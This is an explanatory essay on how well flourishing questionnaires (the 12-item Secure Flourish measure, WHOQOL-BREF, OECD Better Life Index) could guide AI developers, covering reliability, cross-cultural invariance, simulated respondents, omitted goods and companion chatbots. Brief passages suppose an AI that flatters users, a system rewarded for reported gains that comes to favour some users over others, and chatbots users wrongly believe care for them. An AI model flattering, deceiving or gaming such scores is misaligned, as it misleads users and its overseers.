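Here *SD* is the standard deviation of scores in the population and *r* is the reliability. The American standard deviation of 1.66 from the Global Flourishing Study and the American alpha of 0.875 give an error of about 0.59 points. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or 0.83 points. One person's score would have to move by about 1.6 points for noise to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard.

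The woman's average fell by 0.7, but on this evidence alone a researcher could not rule out that she had just answered a little differently the second time. The true margin of error is probably even wider, because alpha does not account for day-to-day changes in mood.

In a trial with 1,000 users in each group, the same error would add an uncertainty of about 0.04 points to the difference between the groups. Real differences in how people's lives went would add more uncertainty, but the trial could still detect an effect much too small to see in any one user. A company can therefore get a useful answer about whether its new model is better for users on average. But if it showed each user a monthly flourishing score, most of the changes would mean very little.

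### Where the lists come from

However well a questionnaire passes these tests, someone had to decide what it should ask about. The three instruments' developers decided this in different ways.

VanderWeele used two criteria: nearly everyone wants the thing, and people seek it as an end in itself, not only for what it brings. They rule out fame, which many people would hate, and a university degree, which most people want for what it leads to. In his view, financial security meets only the first criterion, and the other five domains meet both.

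The WHOQOL researchers consulted people, and all 15 centres regarded the 24 facets in the final list as important for quality of life. When Harper and colleagues later shortened the questionnaire, they replaced three of the statistically best items because a panel thought others expressed the concept better. Asking people what matters to them is about as direct as evidence gets. But the consultations included patients and health professionals and were meant to produce a tool for medicine, which may explain why the list includes the need for medical treatment and leaves out character.

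The OECD relied on experts. Its work on well-being grew out of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Commission, a group led by economists that urged governments to look beyond GDP. Visitors to the Better Life Index can weight its 11 topics as they like but can't add one, so someone who cares most about religion can't include it. For the three core survey questions, the OECD consulted more than 20 specialists and applied four criteria: statistical properties, brevity, policy relevance and consistency. Those are good criteria for a government survey, but they don't include how much a thing matters to the person answering.

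### From "almost everyone wants it" to "it is good for them"

VanderWeele's criteria come closest to explaining why the items would be good for people. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *Utilitarianism*. He wrote that the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Critics replied that "audible" means able to be heard, while "desirable" means worth wanting.

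Almost everyone wants the good opinion of others, and many people want it for its own sake, so it would pass VanderWeele's two tests about as well as character does. But a developer that put it on the list would have a reason to build an AI that flatters its users. The tests can also leave out real goods, such as an accurate view of one's own faults, which few people want.

How much the step proves depends on the theory of well-being one starts from. On a desire theory, what is good for a person depends on what that particular person wants. If 95% of people want close friends, that is a good first guess about a new user, but it is no reason to think close friends would benefit a hermit who has thought about it and prefers to be alone. On an objective-list theory, wanting something doesn't make it good, but widespread desire can still be evidence that it is, especially when it comes from people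 who have lived both with and without the thing. A hedonist would say that only happiness belongs on the list as an end, and that people who want the other items as ends are mistaken.

Validation can't close this gap, because Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues asked people how content they were with their relationships, not whether they wanted relationships or why. A model's instructions could still treat the five domains as sensible defaults, so that the assistant would assume the woman cares about her friends and her health until she gives it a reason to think otherwise.

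### Correlations without a theory

Alexandrova and Haybron think the usual way of validating well-being questionnaires is sound in principle. A measure should start from a plausible idea of what it measures, people's answers should track it, and the results should fit what else is known. Physicists developed the thermometer in a similar way, using their idea of temperature and their instruments to correct each other. This defence assumes that data can correct a theory of well-being, which some moral philosophers would deny.

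They object to what researchers do in practice, which they call "theory avoidant" because it favours statistical tests and mostly ignores the philosophical question of what well-being is. One of their examples is PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its makers started with a long list of English words for moods and used factor analysis to shorten it. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. It has the right statistical properties, but hardly anyone who began by asking which feelings matter most in a life would have chosen it.

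They also point out that a "plausible" correlation is a loose standard, since nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else. The five-country study of the 12 items gives this some support. Mexicans were more satisfied with life than Americans, and Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues counted the same finding in the World Values Survey as confirmation. On relationships, the Chinese workers scored high and the Americans low, whereas a Gallup index had put the Americans near the top and the Chinese at the bottom. The researchers noted that their result fitted the importance of social harmony in Chinese culture. Both interpretations may be right, but a test is not very strict if a measure can pass it whether or not its results match those of other surveys.

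Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess a measure's *normative validity*, their term for whether it respects what is important about the thing it measures. At the very least, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats its subject as important. The 12-item measure would easily meet this requirement. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues give philosophical reasons for some of their choices, citing Aristotle in support of the character items, for example. But the requirement is too weak to determine whether character should count as much as health in the average.

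Alexandrova, in *Well-being and philosophy of science*, had already suggested that validating measures calls for "mid-level" theories instead of grand ones. For a companion chatbot, such a theory might describe a good life for adults who live alone and how a chatbot's company fits into it. It would be much easier to test than hedonism and much more useful to a developer.

### Agreement without a theory

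A developer might answer that it can't wait for philosophers to agree, and The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* makes this argument. Its writers, who come from AI research, surveyed theories of well-being and remained confused about which was right. But they found wide agreement on concrete things that make lives go well, such as supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotions. The essay argues that people have flourished without a settled theory, so developers can use imperfect measures without one, as long as they remember that "the map (wellbeing measurement) is not the territory (actual wellbeing)".

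This is a good reply in most ordinary cases. Friendship is usually pleasant, most people want it, and it appears on most objective lists, so a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist can all recommend it. They can agree that an assistant should encourage a user to call his friends without settling their dispute, just as doctors can treat patients without an agreed philosophical definition of health.

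However, the agreement covers which things are good but not how much each one counts. All three theorists could accept the six domains and still disagree about whether the woman is better off, because she became happier but less financially secure.

The theories also disagree about some of the products that developers sell, though they agree that friends are good for people. Suppose a man spends his evenings with a chatbot he wrongly believes cares about him, and he enjoys it enormously. A hedonist does not object to the false belief in itself. An objective-list theorist who values real friendship does, and so does a desire theorist if the man wants someone to care about him.

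The Gradient essay also takes a side, arguing that human benefit must ultimately come down to people's lived experience, and that things like democracy and education matter because of their effects on it. Anyone who thinks the man is worse off for being deceived, however good his evenings feel, has to reject this view. A developer can still use a working list without settling the theory, but it will have to choose between theories when it deals with companion chatbots.

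### The good and the report of it

Even if everyone agreed that close relationships belong on the list, the questionnaire records only how content a person is with them. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues based the two relationship items on loneliness research, which studies the gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want. That gap can close because friends become kinder or because the person wants less.

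A wife whose husband is secretly having an affair may give both items a 10. If she finds out, her score will drop sharply, though her marriage was in trouble all along. A man with several devoted friends may answer 5 because his brother has more. Both could be honest and understand the question. Better wording wouldn't help much, because they are reporting how they feel about their relationships, which is what the items measure.

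This gap is small for happiness, since how happy people say they usually feel is close to how happy they are, apart from errors caused by forgetting or wanting to look cheerful. It is much larger for character, because a conscientious person may hesitate to claim that she *always* acts to promote good in all circumstances, while a smug person agrees at once.

Self-rated health can be compared with outside figures. In the five-country study, the Chinese workers rated their health highest, closely followed by the Mexicans and Cambodians, and the Americans were among the lowest. According to World Health Organization figures for 2015, a 60-year-old could expect 18.1 more years of healthy life in the United States, 15.9 in China and 10.5 in Cambodia. The samples don't represent their countries, so the two rankings need not match. But Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues themselves suspect that people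 judge their health against an ideal that depends partly on how much contact they have with doctors.

An AI assistant can change both the good and the standard by which people judge it. A woman may become less content with her marriage if the assistant tells her what a supportive one looks like, or more content if it tells her that all couples quarrel the way she and her spouse do, before anything in the marriage has changed. Her survey answer could accurately report how she feels in either case, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether her marriage had improved.

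## Do the scores mean the same thing in different cultures?

Indonesia's average in the Global Flourishing Study was more than two points higher than Japan's. Part of this gap may come from differences in how people in the two countries use a scale from 0 to 10, rather than from differences in their lives. A company with users in both countries would probably find a similar gap in its own surveys, and might conclude that its assistant serves Indonesians much better.

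A survey has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying well-being give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. Researchers have tested the 12-item measure and the WHOQOL-BREF for this, with mixed results.

### A model of one answer

The usual model treats an answer as a sum:

$$y = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the answer, η is the person's true well-being and ε is random error. The intercept τ is the answer the model predicts for someone whose well-being is 0. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when well-being improves by one point.

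Suppose two users in different countries both have a true well-being of 7 and a loading of 0.8, but the first has an intercept of 1 and the second has an intercept of 0. Ignoring error, the first reports 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 and the second reports 5.6, a difference of one point even though they are equally well off.

A developer can avoid this problem by comparing changes in scores. If both users' well-being improves from 7 to 8, their answers each rise by 0.8, to 7.4 and 6.4. The intercepts cancel because each user's intercept is the same before and after.

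If the second user's loading is 0.4 instead, the same improvement raises his answer from 2.8 to 3.2, half as much as the first user's. Comparing changes doesn't solve this problem, because the loading multiplies the change itself. A system rewarded for reported gains would receive a larger reward for improving the first user's life by 0.6 points (a reported gain of 0.48) than for improving the second user's by a whole point (0.40). It would come to favour people whose answers rise most for the same improvement, even if nobody at the company intended that.

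The developer could try dividing each group's gains by the standard deviation of its answers. If true well-being has a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, the answers have standard deviations of about 1.6 and 0.8, and both gains come to half a standard deviation. But the second group's answers might vary less because its members' lives really are more alike. The correction would then exaggerate its gains, and the developer can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

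### Three levels of invariance

Researchers estimate intercepts and loadings for whole groups, and test them in steps. Each step keeps the earlier requirements and adds one.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which domain | The structure of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Changes in scores, and how closely well-being goes with things like income |
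| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels |

Comparing changes also requires each group's intercepts to stay the same between the two surveys. An assistant that alters people's standards could upset this.

*Cross-national validation of the MHQoL* follows the usual procedure to test a questionnaire about mental health and quality of life. The configural model fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.997. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI slightly, to 0.993. Requiring equal thresholds, which serve as intercepts when a question has only a few possible answers, lowered it to 0.961. A CFI of 0.961 is good for a single model, but a drop of more than about 0.01 between models usually counts as a failure. When the researchers let thresholds differ for the items on self-image, independence, relationships and physical health, the CFI returned to 0.993.

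Researchers call this result *partial scalar invariance*. Under the usual guidelines, they can still compare group averages if enough of the questionnaire works the same way everywhere. Here, the reported degrees of freedom imply that only 4 of the 20 added requirements remained.

The guidelines also refer to averages estimated by the model, which uses the items that passed the test to put the groups on a common scale. People usually report a plain average for the 12-item measure. That average still includes the items that failed the test, so it isn't guaranteed to be on a common scale across groups.

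### Tests of the 12 items

Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues found configural, metric and partial scalar invariance across their five samples. This is a fairly good result, since the samples differed in age, income and occupation as well as nationality. Metric invariance means the loadings were equal, so a one-point improvement should show up about equally in all five groups. The study also ranked the countries, putting the Americans last in every domain except happiness and financial security. That ranking is less secure because it depends on the intercepts, some of which differed.

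The preprint *Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* used answers from 124,993 people in 23 countries in the second wave of the Global Flourishing Study. Its method lets each item's parameters vary with country, age and gender, but starts from a strong assumption that any given difference is zero unless the data show otherwise. It does not test whether all countries pass each level of invariance together.

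The grouping into six domains mostly held up, but every one of the 12 items worked differently in at least one country. This is less serious than it sounds, because with 23 countries and several parameters per item, each item had dozens of chances to show a difference, and a sample this large can reveal differences too small to matter. According to the preprint, the measure is partially invariant. For a developer, the size of the differences matters much more than the number of items affected.

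Age also changed the intercepts of 5 of the 12 items, so comparisons can be wrong even within a single country. If a company redesigned its app and attracted more retired people, its users' average score could rise or fall even though the app had not changed anyone's life.

Koreans and Americans seem to blur together similar domains of well-being. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, based on 1,217 adults, found that answers about happiness, mental health and meaning clustered closely. Americans' answers had much the same pattern.

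### Tests of the WHO questionnaires

WHOQOL-BREF scores may not be comparable across countries either, even though researchers in 15 places developed its parent questionnaire together. *Cross-national comparability of the WHOQOL-BREF* (Theuns, Hofmans and colleagues, 2010) compared students in Flanders and Iran. Quality of life had a broadly similar structure in both groups, but none of the physical or psychological items, which make up 13 of the 24 specific questions, worked the same way in both. Since everyone was a student, age and schooling are unlikely to explain much of this. Theuns and colleagues advise "great caution" in comparing countries.

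*Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* reports that 8 of 11 items on physical quality of life worked differently between cultures. On two items, respondents in Zimbabwe did not use the five answer options in the expected order, so the researchers merged the two lowest options and the two highest. They handled the other differences by treating an item as a separate question in each country where it worked differently, and they had to drop two items for Zimbabwe. The adjusted scale was highly reliable (0.92), which suggests that researchers can correct for such differences if they have enough data from each country.

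The questionnaire's structure is sometimes in doubt even within one country. *Psychometric evaluation of an interview-administered version of the WHOQOL-BREF questionnaire* (Uddin and Islam, 2019) found that the original form poorly fitted data from 2,425 people in a rural district of Bangladesh. Kalfoss (2021), in a Norwegian study, notes mixed findings on whether the WHOQOL-BREF is invariant, including one study that found it invariant between men and women but not between age groups.

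Whether scores can be compared depends as much on the countries as on the questionnaire. The WHO-5 is a much shorter questionnaire, with five statements about recent mood. According to *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, it failed even the configural test in 15 European countries until the researchers dropped the first statement. The remaining four then passed the metric test but failed the scalar one. *Is the meaning of subjective well-being similar in Latin American countries?* reports that the full set of five statements passed every test, including the scalar one. Chile's average was 0.77 standard deviations below Guatemala's, and the invariance result is a good reason to take that gap seriously. A shared language probably helped, because most Latin American countries can use nearly the same Spanish text.

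### What people think the questions ask

These tests can show that an item works differently in some country, but not why, so researchers also interview people about the wording. Gallup did this by telephone in 22 countries in 2021, while preparing the Global Flourishing Study. Interviewers put five of the draft questions to 116 people, usually about five per country, and after each question asked them to explain it in their own words. The five included two from the 12-item measure, on whether one's activities are worthwhile and whether one can give up some happiness now for more later.

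For each question, more than 95% of people gave an answer that matched what was asked. In the Philippines, 40% misunderstood the question about worthwhile activities, but the sample was so small that this is about two people. One person in India also misunderstood it. A few people in China, the Philippines and South Africa misunderstood the question about giving up happiness. People had similar trouble with the three questions that are not among the 12. For example, 40% of the Ukrainians misunderstood one about freedom, and 40% of the Argentinians and Nigerians misunderstood one about discrimination.

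People who understood a question correctly still interpreted it in different ways. Nearly everywhere, they took giving up happiness to mean some kind of sacrifice, but in Egypt the answers varied so much that the analysts couldn't agree on a common interpretation. Kenyans said "worthwhile" meant satisfaction, contentment, or benefiting oneself and others. The analysts suggested analysing each country separately and treating the same item in different countries as closely related but not identical questions.

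Five interviews can reveal a bad translation, but they can't show how common a misunderstanding is. They also don't test the intercepts, because a Japanese and an Indonesian respondent might explain a question in the same words and still disagree about whether to give a decent life a 6 or an 8.

The answer options are also hard to translate, because the step from "satisfied" to "very satisfied" may be larger in one language than in another. *The World Health Organization Quality of Life Assessment (WHOQOL)* (WHOQOL Group, 1998) describes how the organisers dealt with this. They specified the two ends of each scale, then found the words in each language that best marked the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them. The 12-item measure mostly avoids the problem because it labels only 0 and 10, but people then have to decide for themselves what a 7 means.

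### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use a scale, whatever the question is about. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. Some people avoid high numbers out of modesty, which acts like a lower intercept. Some prefer the ends of the scale, so a small improvement can take them from 8 to 10, which acts like a higher loading. Others tend to agree with any statement.

A high number is the favourable answer to every item on the 12-item measure, so someone who tends to agree with everything gets a good score. The WHOQOL-BREF has three questions where a high number is unfavourable, which partly offsets this habit.

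Invariance tests can miss a response style because they detect items that behave differently from the other items. If everyone in a country marked themselves down by one point on all 12 questions, no item would stand out, and the shift would be interpreted as lower well-being. Similarly, if all the loadings in a country were half as large as elsewhere, the difference could be mistaken for a sign that people's lives there are more alike. A questionnaire could therefore pass every test and still have the problem of the two users with different loadings.

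The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues developed one remedy, *anchoring vignettes*, in the early 2000s. Everyone rates the same imaginary person, based on a short description, as well as themselves. Suppose Ana has two friends she sees every week but nobody she could call at night. One user rates Ana's relationships 7 and her own 6. Another rates Ana's 4 and her own 5. The first user's raw score is higher, but the second has the better relationships when Ana is the reference point, because she rates her own above Ana's and the first user rates hers below.

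In surveys by King and his colleagues, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers took the ratings of the vignettes into account.

The method assumes that everyone pictures Ana's situation in roughly the same way and that each person judges Ana by the standard they use for themselves. Either assumption can fail. Someone in a village where families live together may wonder why Ana needs friends to call at night, and many people judge strangers more kindly than themselves. Vignettes also make the survey longer, which is a problem for a company whose users can close the window at any time.

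An AI developer can also use these vignettes to check whether a user's standards have changed. If a woman rates Ana's relationships lower after a month of conversations with the AI than she did before, her idea of a good relationship has probably become more demanding. A fall in her rating of her own relationships would then be weaker evidence that they had got worse.

### Simulated respondents

Surveying people in dozens of countries is expensive, so a developer could instead describe each user to the language model it already has and ask the model to rate satisfaction as that user would. Two studies have compared such predictions with real answers from the World Values Survey, in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10.

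Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues used four language models to predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were, based on descriptions of them (*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, 2025). The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression trained on part of the survey. The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people.

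The models also made countries look much too similar. After adjusting for things like income and health, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models mostly predicted differences of half a point or less. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the predictions didn't reflect this at all. Errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access. One reason is that satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere.

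An experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggests how this happens. They gave the models fabricated research in which one imaginary condition, such as hearing unicorn voices, raised satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. Three of the four models then based their predictions for new phrases on how closely the wording resembled one or the other. If models treat real life in a similar way, they will apply what people write about money or education in rich countries to places where the facts are different.

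The models in that study are now old. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on data from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The models estimated the link between income and average satisfaction fairly accurately. Average satisfaction was 0.22 points higher for each step up a ten-step income ladder, and the models predicted 0.24 to 0.28.

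But the simulated people's answers were too alike. Within income groups, the real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17, and the models' predictions had standard deviations 24% to 60% smaller. The models reproduced the pattern that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones, but matched it only moderately well from country to country. They also often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied, the figure a developer worried about harm would most want to know.

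Some of this compression arises because Powdthavee asked for each person's single most likely answer, and best guesses vary less than real answers do. Regressions trained on the real answers also gave predictions that varied too little.

The main difficulty would remain even if models imitated survey answers perfectly, because they would also reproduce people's response styles. Simulated Japanese users would report lower scores than simulated Indonesians, and the developer still wouldn't know why. A prediction based on someone's age, job and income also can't show how a month with the assistant affected them. Powdthavee suggests using simulations more modestly, to find the groups whose answers are likely to vary most and check those with real people first.

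### Agreement on the list

People in different cultures may want different things from life even if their scores are perfectly comparable. A community may understand every item and still rank harmony or duty to God above everything the survey measures. For example, a devout woman might believe that divorce would break a promise to God. If she left her husband, she could answer all 12 questions accurately a year later, score higher than before, and still think she had done something terribly wrong. Invariance tests can't detect this, because they only analyse answers to questions already in the survey.

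For a developer that uses the survey as a specification, the list of domains matters and the intercepts and loadings don't, because only the list would affect the advice the assistant gives this woman before she decides.

The usual ways of building an international questionnaire favour what cultures have in common. The WHOQOL investigators ranked about 1,000 candidate questions by how much each revealed about quality of life in their own culture, and the organisers combined the rankings. A question ranked first in Bangkok and last everywhere else would have had little chance of being selected. The focus groups persuaded them to add a facet on spirituality, but the organisers later dropped a question about satisfaction with one's spiritual life because it failed to distinguish sick people from healthy ones. That test is sensible for a medical questionnaire, but it is a poor way to find out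 whether spiritual life matters. They also dropped a facet on providing for and supporting other people, mainly because its items performed badly in the statistical tests. This omission is a serious gap in places where caring for one's parents is a central duty.

To make up for some of this, the WHOQOL Group let each centre add one or two national questions for any facet the shared questions did not cover well enough. The centre in Thailand, where most people are Buddhist, added a question about how well people can get rid of negative feelings through meditation.

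*Ordinal-To-Interval Scale Conversion Tables and National Items* (Krägeloh, Billington and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers in New Zealand held focus groups to find out what the WHOQOL had missed and wrote 46 candidate questions. A random sample of 585 people rated how important these were, which cut the list to 24, and another 808 people answered those alongside the existing questionnaire. A developer could copy this procedure in each of its main markets at modest cost. The results would be better evidence of what users there care about than a dimension added at headquarters, such as the one for faith in Gloo's benchmark.

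But national questions are scored separately, so they don't affect the main result. If an assistant raised scores on the shared questions in Thailand while people became worse at calming themselves through meditation, the developer would have to decide which mattered more. It could at least ask the people affected, as the WHOQOL pilot did with 41 questions about how important each facet was to the person answering.

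## What do the instruments leave out?

A person can lose a skill, several friends or the habit of making their own decisions without changing any answer on the 12-item measure. Locally written questions can fill gaps that matter in one country. But the three instruments have no question about some goods that people value almost everywhere, or only one that covers a small part of the good.

### Nine goods and the wording of the questions

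The names of the domains and facets can be misleading. The WHOQOL-BREF is a short form with only one question per facet, and that question can be much narrower than the facet's name. For the facet that Harper lists as "opportunities for acquiring new information and skills", the question is only about how available everyday information is. The question for freedom, physical safety and security is only about how safe the person feels, and the one for thinking, learning, memory and concentration is only about how well they can concentrate.

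The table is therefore based on the wording of the items and on the definitions in the OECD's *Reader's guide*. The Human Flourishing Program's *Our Flourishing Measures* gives the full wording of the items in the 12-item measure.

| Good | WHOQOL-BREF | Better Life Index | Secure Flourish measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | None | None | None |
| Knowledge and true belief | Partly: access to everyday information | Partly: school tests at age 15 | None |
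| Skill and achievement | Partly: daily activities, capacity for work | Partly: the same school tests | None |
| Practical reason (working out how to live) | None | None | Partly: understanding one's purpose, putting off happiness |
| Play | Partly: opportunity for leisure | Partly: time off | None |
| Spirituality | Partly: whether life feels meaningful | None | Partly: understanding one's purpose |
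| Civic voice | None | Yes: voter turnout, having no say in government | None |
| Fair treatment | None | Partly: gaps between men and women in pay, hours and feeling safe | None |
| The good of others | None | None | Partly: always acting to promote good |

The Better Life Index covers civic voice and fair treatment best, as expected of statistics collected for governments. Its figures on knowledge stop at age 15, so they wouldn't change even if an assistant made every adult in a country worse at checking facts.

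The researchers who developed the 12 items know about most of these goods. *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* reports that the full survey has 109 distinct questions. The *Questionnaire by Dimension and with Explanatory Notes* (2025) includes questions on freedom to pursue what matters most, feeling capable, discrimination, having a say in government, and whether the person has recently given to charity, volunteered or helped a stranger. The answers to these questions don't affect the flourishing score.

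Knowledge is a special case because self-report questions cannot measure it properly. A man who is confidently wrong about vaccines will report that he is well informed. A developer would have to test users' knowledge to find out whether their beliefs are true.

### Three other lists

A developer could also start from a different list. The psychologist Carol Ryff divides psychological well-being into six components: autonomy, purpose, personal growth, self-acceptance, good relationships, and environmental mastery, which is roughly the ability to manage one's daily affairs. Martin Seligman, another psychologist, lists five, known as PERMA: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning, and achievement.

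VanderWeele and Teubner mention both lists and note that many domains recur, so their arguments about AI should apply to other measures too. This is true of relationships and meaning, but the lists differ on autonomy and achievement, and an assistant that drafts people's letters and advises them on decisions can easily affect both. A developer using Ryff's list would have to check whether users still make up their own minds, and one using Seligman's would have to check whether they still accomplish things themselves.

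Neither list includes physical health or money, so if the woman with the failing marriage fell behind on her rent, her score on either would not directly change.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a broader list of ten *capabilities*, things that people should be able to do or be: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Affiliation includes protection from discrimination, and control over one's environment includes taking part in politics. Most of the nine goods appear on her list in some form, though true belief as such does not.

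Nussbaum wrote the list as a set of minimum guarantees that governments owe their citizens. She counts opportunities, so a person who could play but prefers to work is not deprived of play. This makes the list a good checklist for a developer writing a specification. It is much harder to use as a measure, because it has no standard questions or scoring rule and unused opportunities are difficult to observe.

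### Skills a user stops practising

A conversational assistant mostly finds information, writes and gives advice. At least in ordinary use, the instruments' gaps on knowledge, skill, autonomy and practical reason therefore matter more than their gap on civic voice.

A housing officer whose job is writing to tenants might begin by asking an assistant to tidy his letters. After a few months it writes them from his notes, and after a year he also uses it to pick out urgent complaints and interpret the regulations. His manager is pleased, he goes home on time, and he worries less about losing his job. Two years on, he can't write a clear letter unaided or tell when the assistant gets a regulation wrong, but all 12 of his survey answers are the same as before or a little higher.

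This is an invented case, but VanderWeele and Teubner expect something like it. They think students who routinely generate essays will probably write less well, and they cite evidence that using these tools can impair cognitive functioning. They suggest that people spend time after each use working out how to do the task better themselves, and that institutions might require users to show they have mastered a task before an AI system helps with it.

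One could reply that people have always given up skills they no longer needed. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone thinks their lives are worse for it. If the housing officer would rather spend his evenings with his children than work on his writing, he may be better off even if his writing gets worse.

The disagreement is partly about whether skill is good in itself. VanderWeele and Teubner believe that reasoning and creative work are part of flourishing itself, so people who hand them over to a machine flourish less. Yet the 12-item measure, which VanderWeele designed, has no question on either. By their account, then, a person's score could hold steady while they lost something essential. VanderWeele and Teubner don't claim the measure is complete, so they aren't contradicting themselves, but the omission is a strong reason not to treat the score as a definition of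 benefit.

Even someone who values skills only for their results should want to know about the loss, because the officer now depends on a product whose price may rise, and he passes on mistakes he used to catch. A developer could measure the loss directly by asking a random sample of users to write a letter and check some claims without help, once at the start and again a year later. The developer would also need a comparison group of people who did not use the assistant, because skills change with practice and age.

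### The same loneliness score, fewer friends

Two of the three instruments include relationships as a domain, and the OECD has a topic for them, but a user's relationships can still deteriorate without changing the score. Ruan and colleagues give the example of a user whose loneliness score has stayed the same. She may now spend fewer hours with loved ones, have fewer people to call when she is ill, and be less close to the people who remain in her life.

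They separate the time people spend together from the quality of the relationship, and divide quality into three parts. Support is the help a relationship provides. Connection is its value to the person for its own sake. The third, *emergent goodness*, is the good a relationship does beyond its benefit to any one member, as when a couple's house is where their neighbors gather. The loss of that kind of good would not appear in anyone's individual score.

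Support is particularly easy to miss because people need it mainly in emergencies. Suppose the woman in this example used to have five people she could ring at night and now has two. The difference does not matter on an ordinary day, especially if a chatbot keeps her company. It matters when she breaks her hip and needs someone to feed the cat, and by then it is too late to make new friends.

This argument is about what could happen, and Ruan and colleagues do not report how often it does. Better survey questions could help measure that. The Global Flourishing Study includes a question on how often people could count on friends or relatives for help when in trouble, and another on whether they feel close to any one special person.

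Records of behaviour are less promising than they sound. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates as one indicator, but a divorce can make someone's life better or worse. Hours spent with other people are more relevant. However, the OECD takes some of its figures on social connections from time-use surveys, which only some member countries conduct, and only every five to ten years, so a company would have to ask its own users.

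### Goods that people stop missing

Since the 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who have been deprived for a long time adjust their hopes to what seems possible. A landless labourer or an oppressed wife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant grief would be unbearable. Researchers who relied on their reports would conclude that little was wrong.

Sen also found this pattern in reports of health. Kerala has long had some of the best schooling and longest lives of any Indian state, while Bihar has done badly on both. Yet people in Kerala reported more illness. Sen's explanation is that people with little education or medical care come to see treatable complaints as normal.

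Health researchers study a related problem in patients, which they call *response shift*. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms. In recalibration, the person's standards change, so that a patient who once rated a pain 7 rates the same pain 4 after experiencing something worse. In reprioritization, the person comes to care about different things. In reconceptualization, the question takes on a new meaning for the person, as when someone asked about their friendships begins to count a chatbot among them.

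A simple model shows why a loss can disappear from the answers. Suppose a person's contentment with their friendships depends on the gap between what they want and what they have:

$$y = 10 - (a - g)$$

Suppose a man answers a survey question about his friendships with 10 minus the number of points by which they fall short of what he wants. If they are at 8 and he wants them at 8, he answers 10. If they decline to 5 while he still wants an 8, he answers 7. Over the following year he gets used to seeing less of people, and his wish falls to 5 as well. He then answers 10 again, although his friendships are much worse than they were at the start.

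The timing of the survey therefore matters, because a developer might see the drop if it asked him after three months but would find none if it waited a year.

Standards can also rise. VanderWeele and Teubner worry that companion chatbots give people unrealistic expectations of sympathy from friends and partners. In the model, *a* would go up and the man would become less content with friends who had not changed. The 12-item measure could detect this drop in contentment, so it is better suited to finding disappointment than resignation.

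Researchers sometimes look for recalibration with a *then-test*. After treatment, they ask patients to re-rate their earlier condition by their current standards, and compare the new rating with the original. If a patient rated her health 6 before treatment and now rates that earlier health 4, her standards have probably changed by about two points. But people remember their past states poorly, so part of the difference may come from faulty memory.

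### Who may overrule a report?

A company that disregards users' reports because they can mislead is open to the objection of paternalism, since somebody at the company would then decide that contented users were badly off. Outsiders often misjudge how well other people's lives are going. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities in the 1990s. Just over half of those with serious, lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, which most people without disabilities would not have guessed.

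Many of the people interviewed had found new purposes and new ways of doing things, so it would be insulting to put all of this down to lowered expectations. Adaptation can improve someone's life or hide a loss, and the survey answer looks the same in both cases.

Outside indicators can help tell them apart without overruling anyone. If a user has agreed to keep a record of her time, the developer could show her that she used to see friends for ten hours a week and now sees them for four, and ask whether that is what she wants. She may reply that all the socialising had exhausted her, or she may be shocked. Either way, she makes the judgement herself, with a fact she might not have noticed. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a company that tracked its users' friendships without asking would also be harming them.

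### Companion chatbots

VanderWeele and Teubner's call to discontinue most or all chatbots that act as friends or partners depends on several of these problems. The chatbots may relieve loneliness in the short term, but VanderWeele and Teubner expect users to have less time and motivation to meet people and to find real friends disappointing by comparison. This would weaken users' capacity for relationships, and because relationships affect happiness, meaning and character, it would harm those too.

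VanderWeele drops the qualifier "most" in a March 2026 post, *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, and writes that relational chatbots "should be eliminated".

The measure supplies one premise of the argument, that relationships are a separate part of a good life, but the rest of the argument needs other support. The premise matters because a company that counted only happiness could be satisfied with a product that cheered people up while they lost their friends.

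The 12 items have no set date for asking them. Suppose a lonely man's relationship score rises from 4 to 5 for his first six months with an AI companion, then drops to 3 for two years. A six-month study would report a gain, but his average over the full two and a half years is 3.4, below the 4 he started with. Trials have only begun to test whether real users follow such a path. VanderWeele and Teubner call for studies of longer-term loneliness and of whether users form new relationships, and they describe their proposal as controversial.

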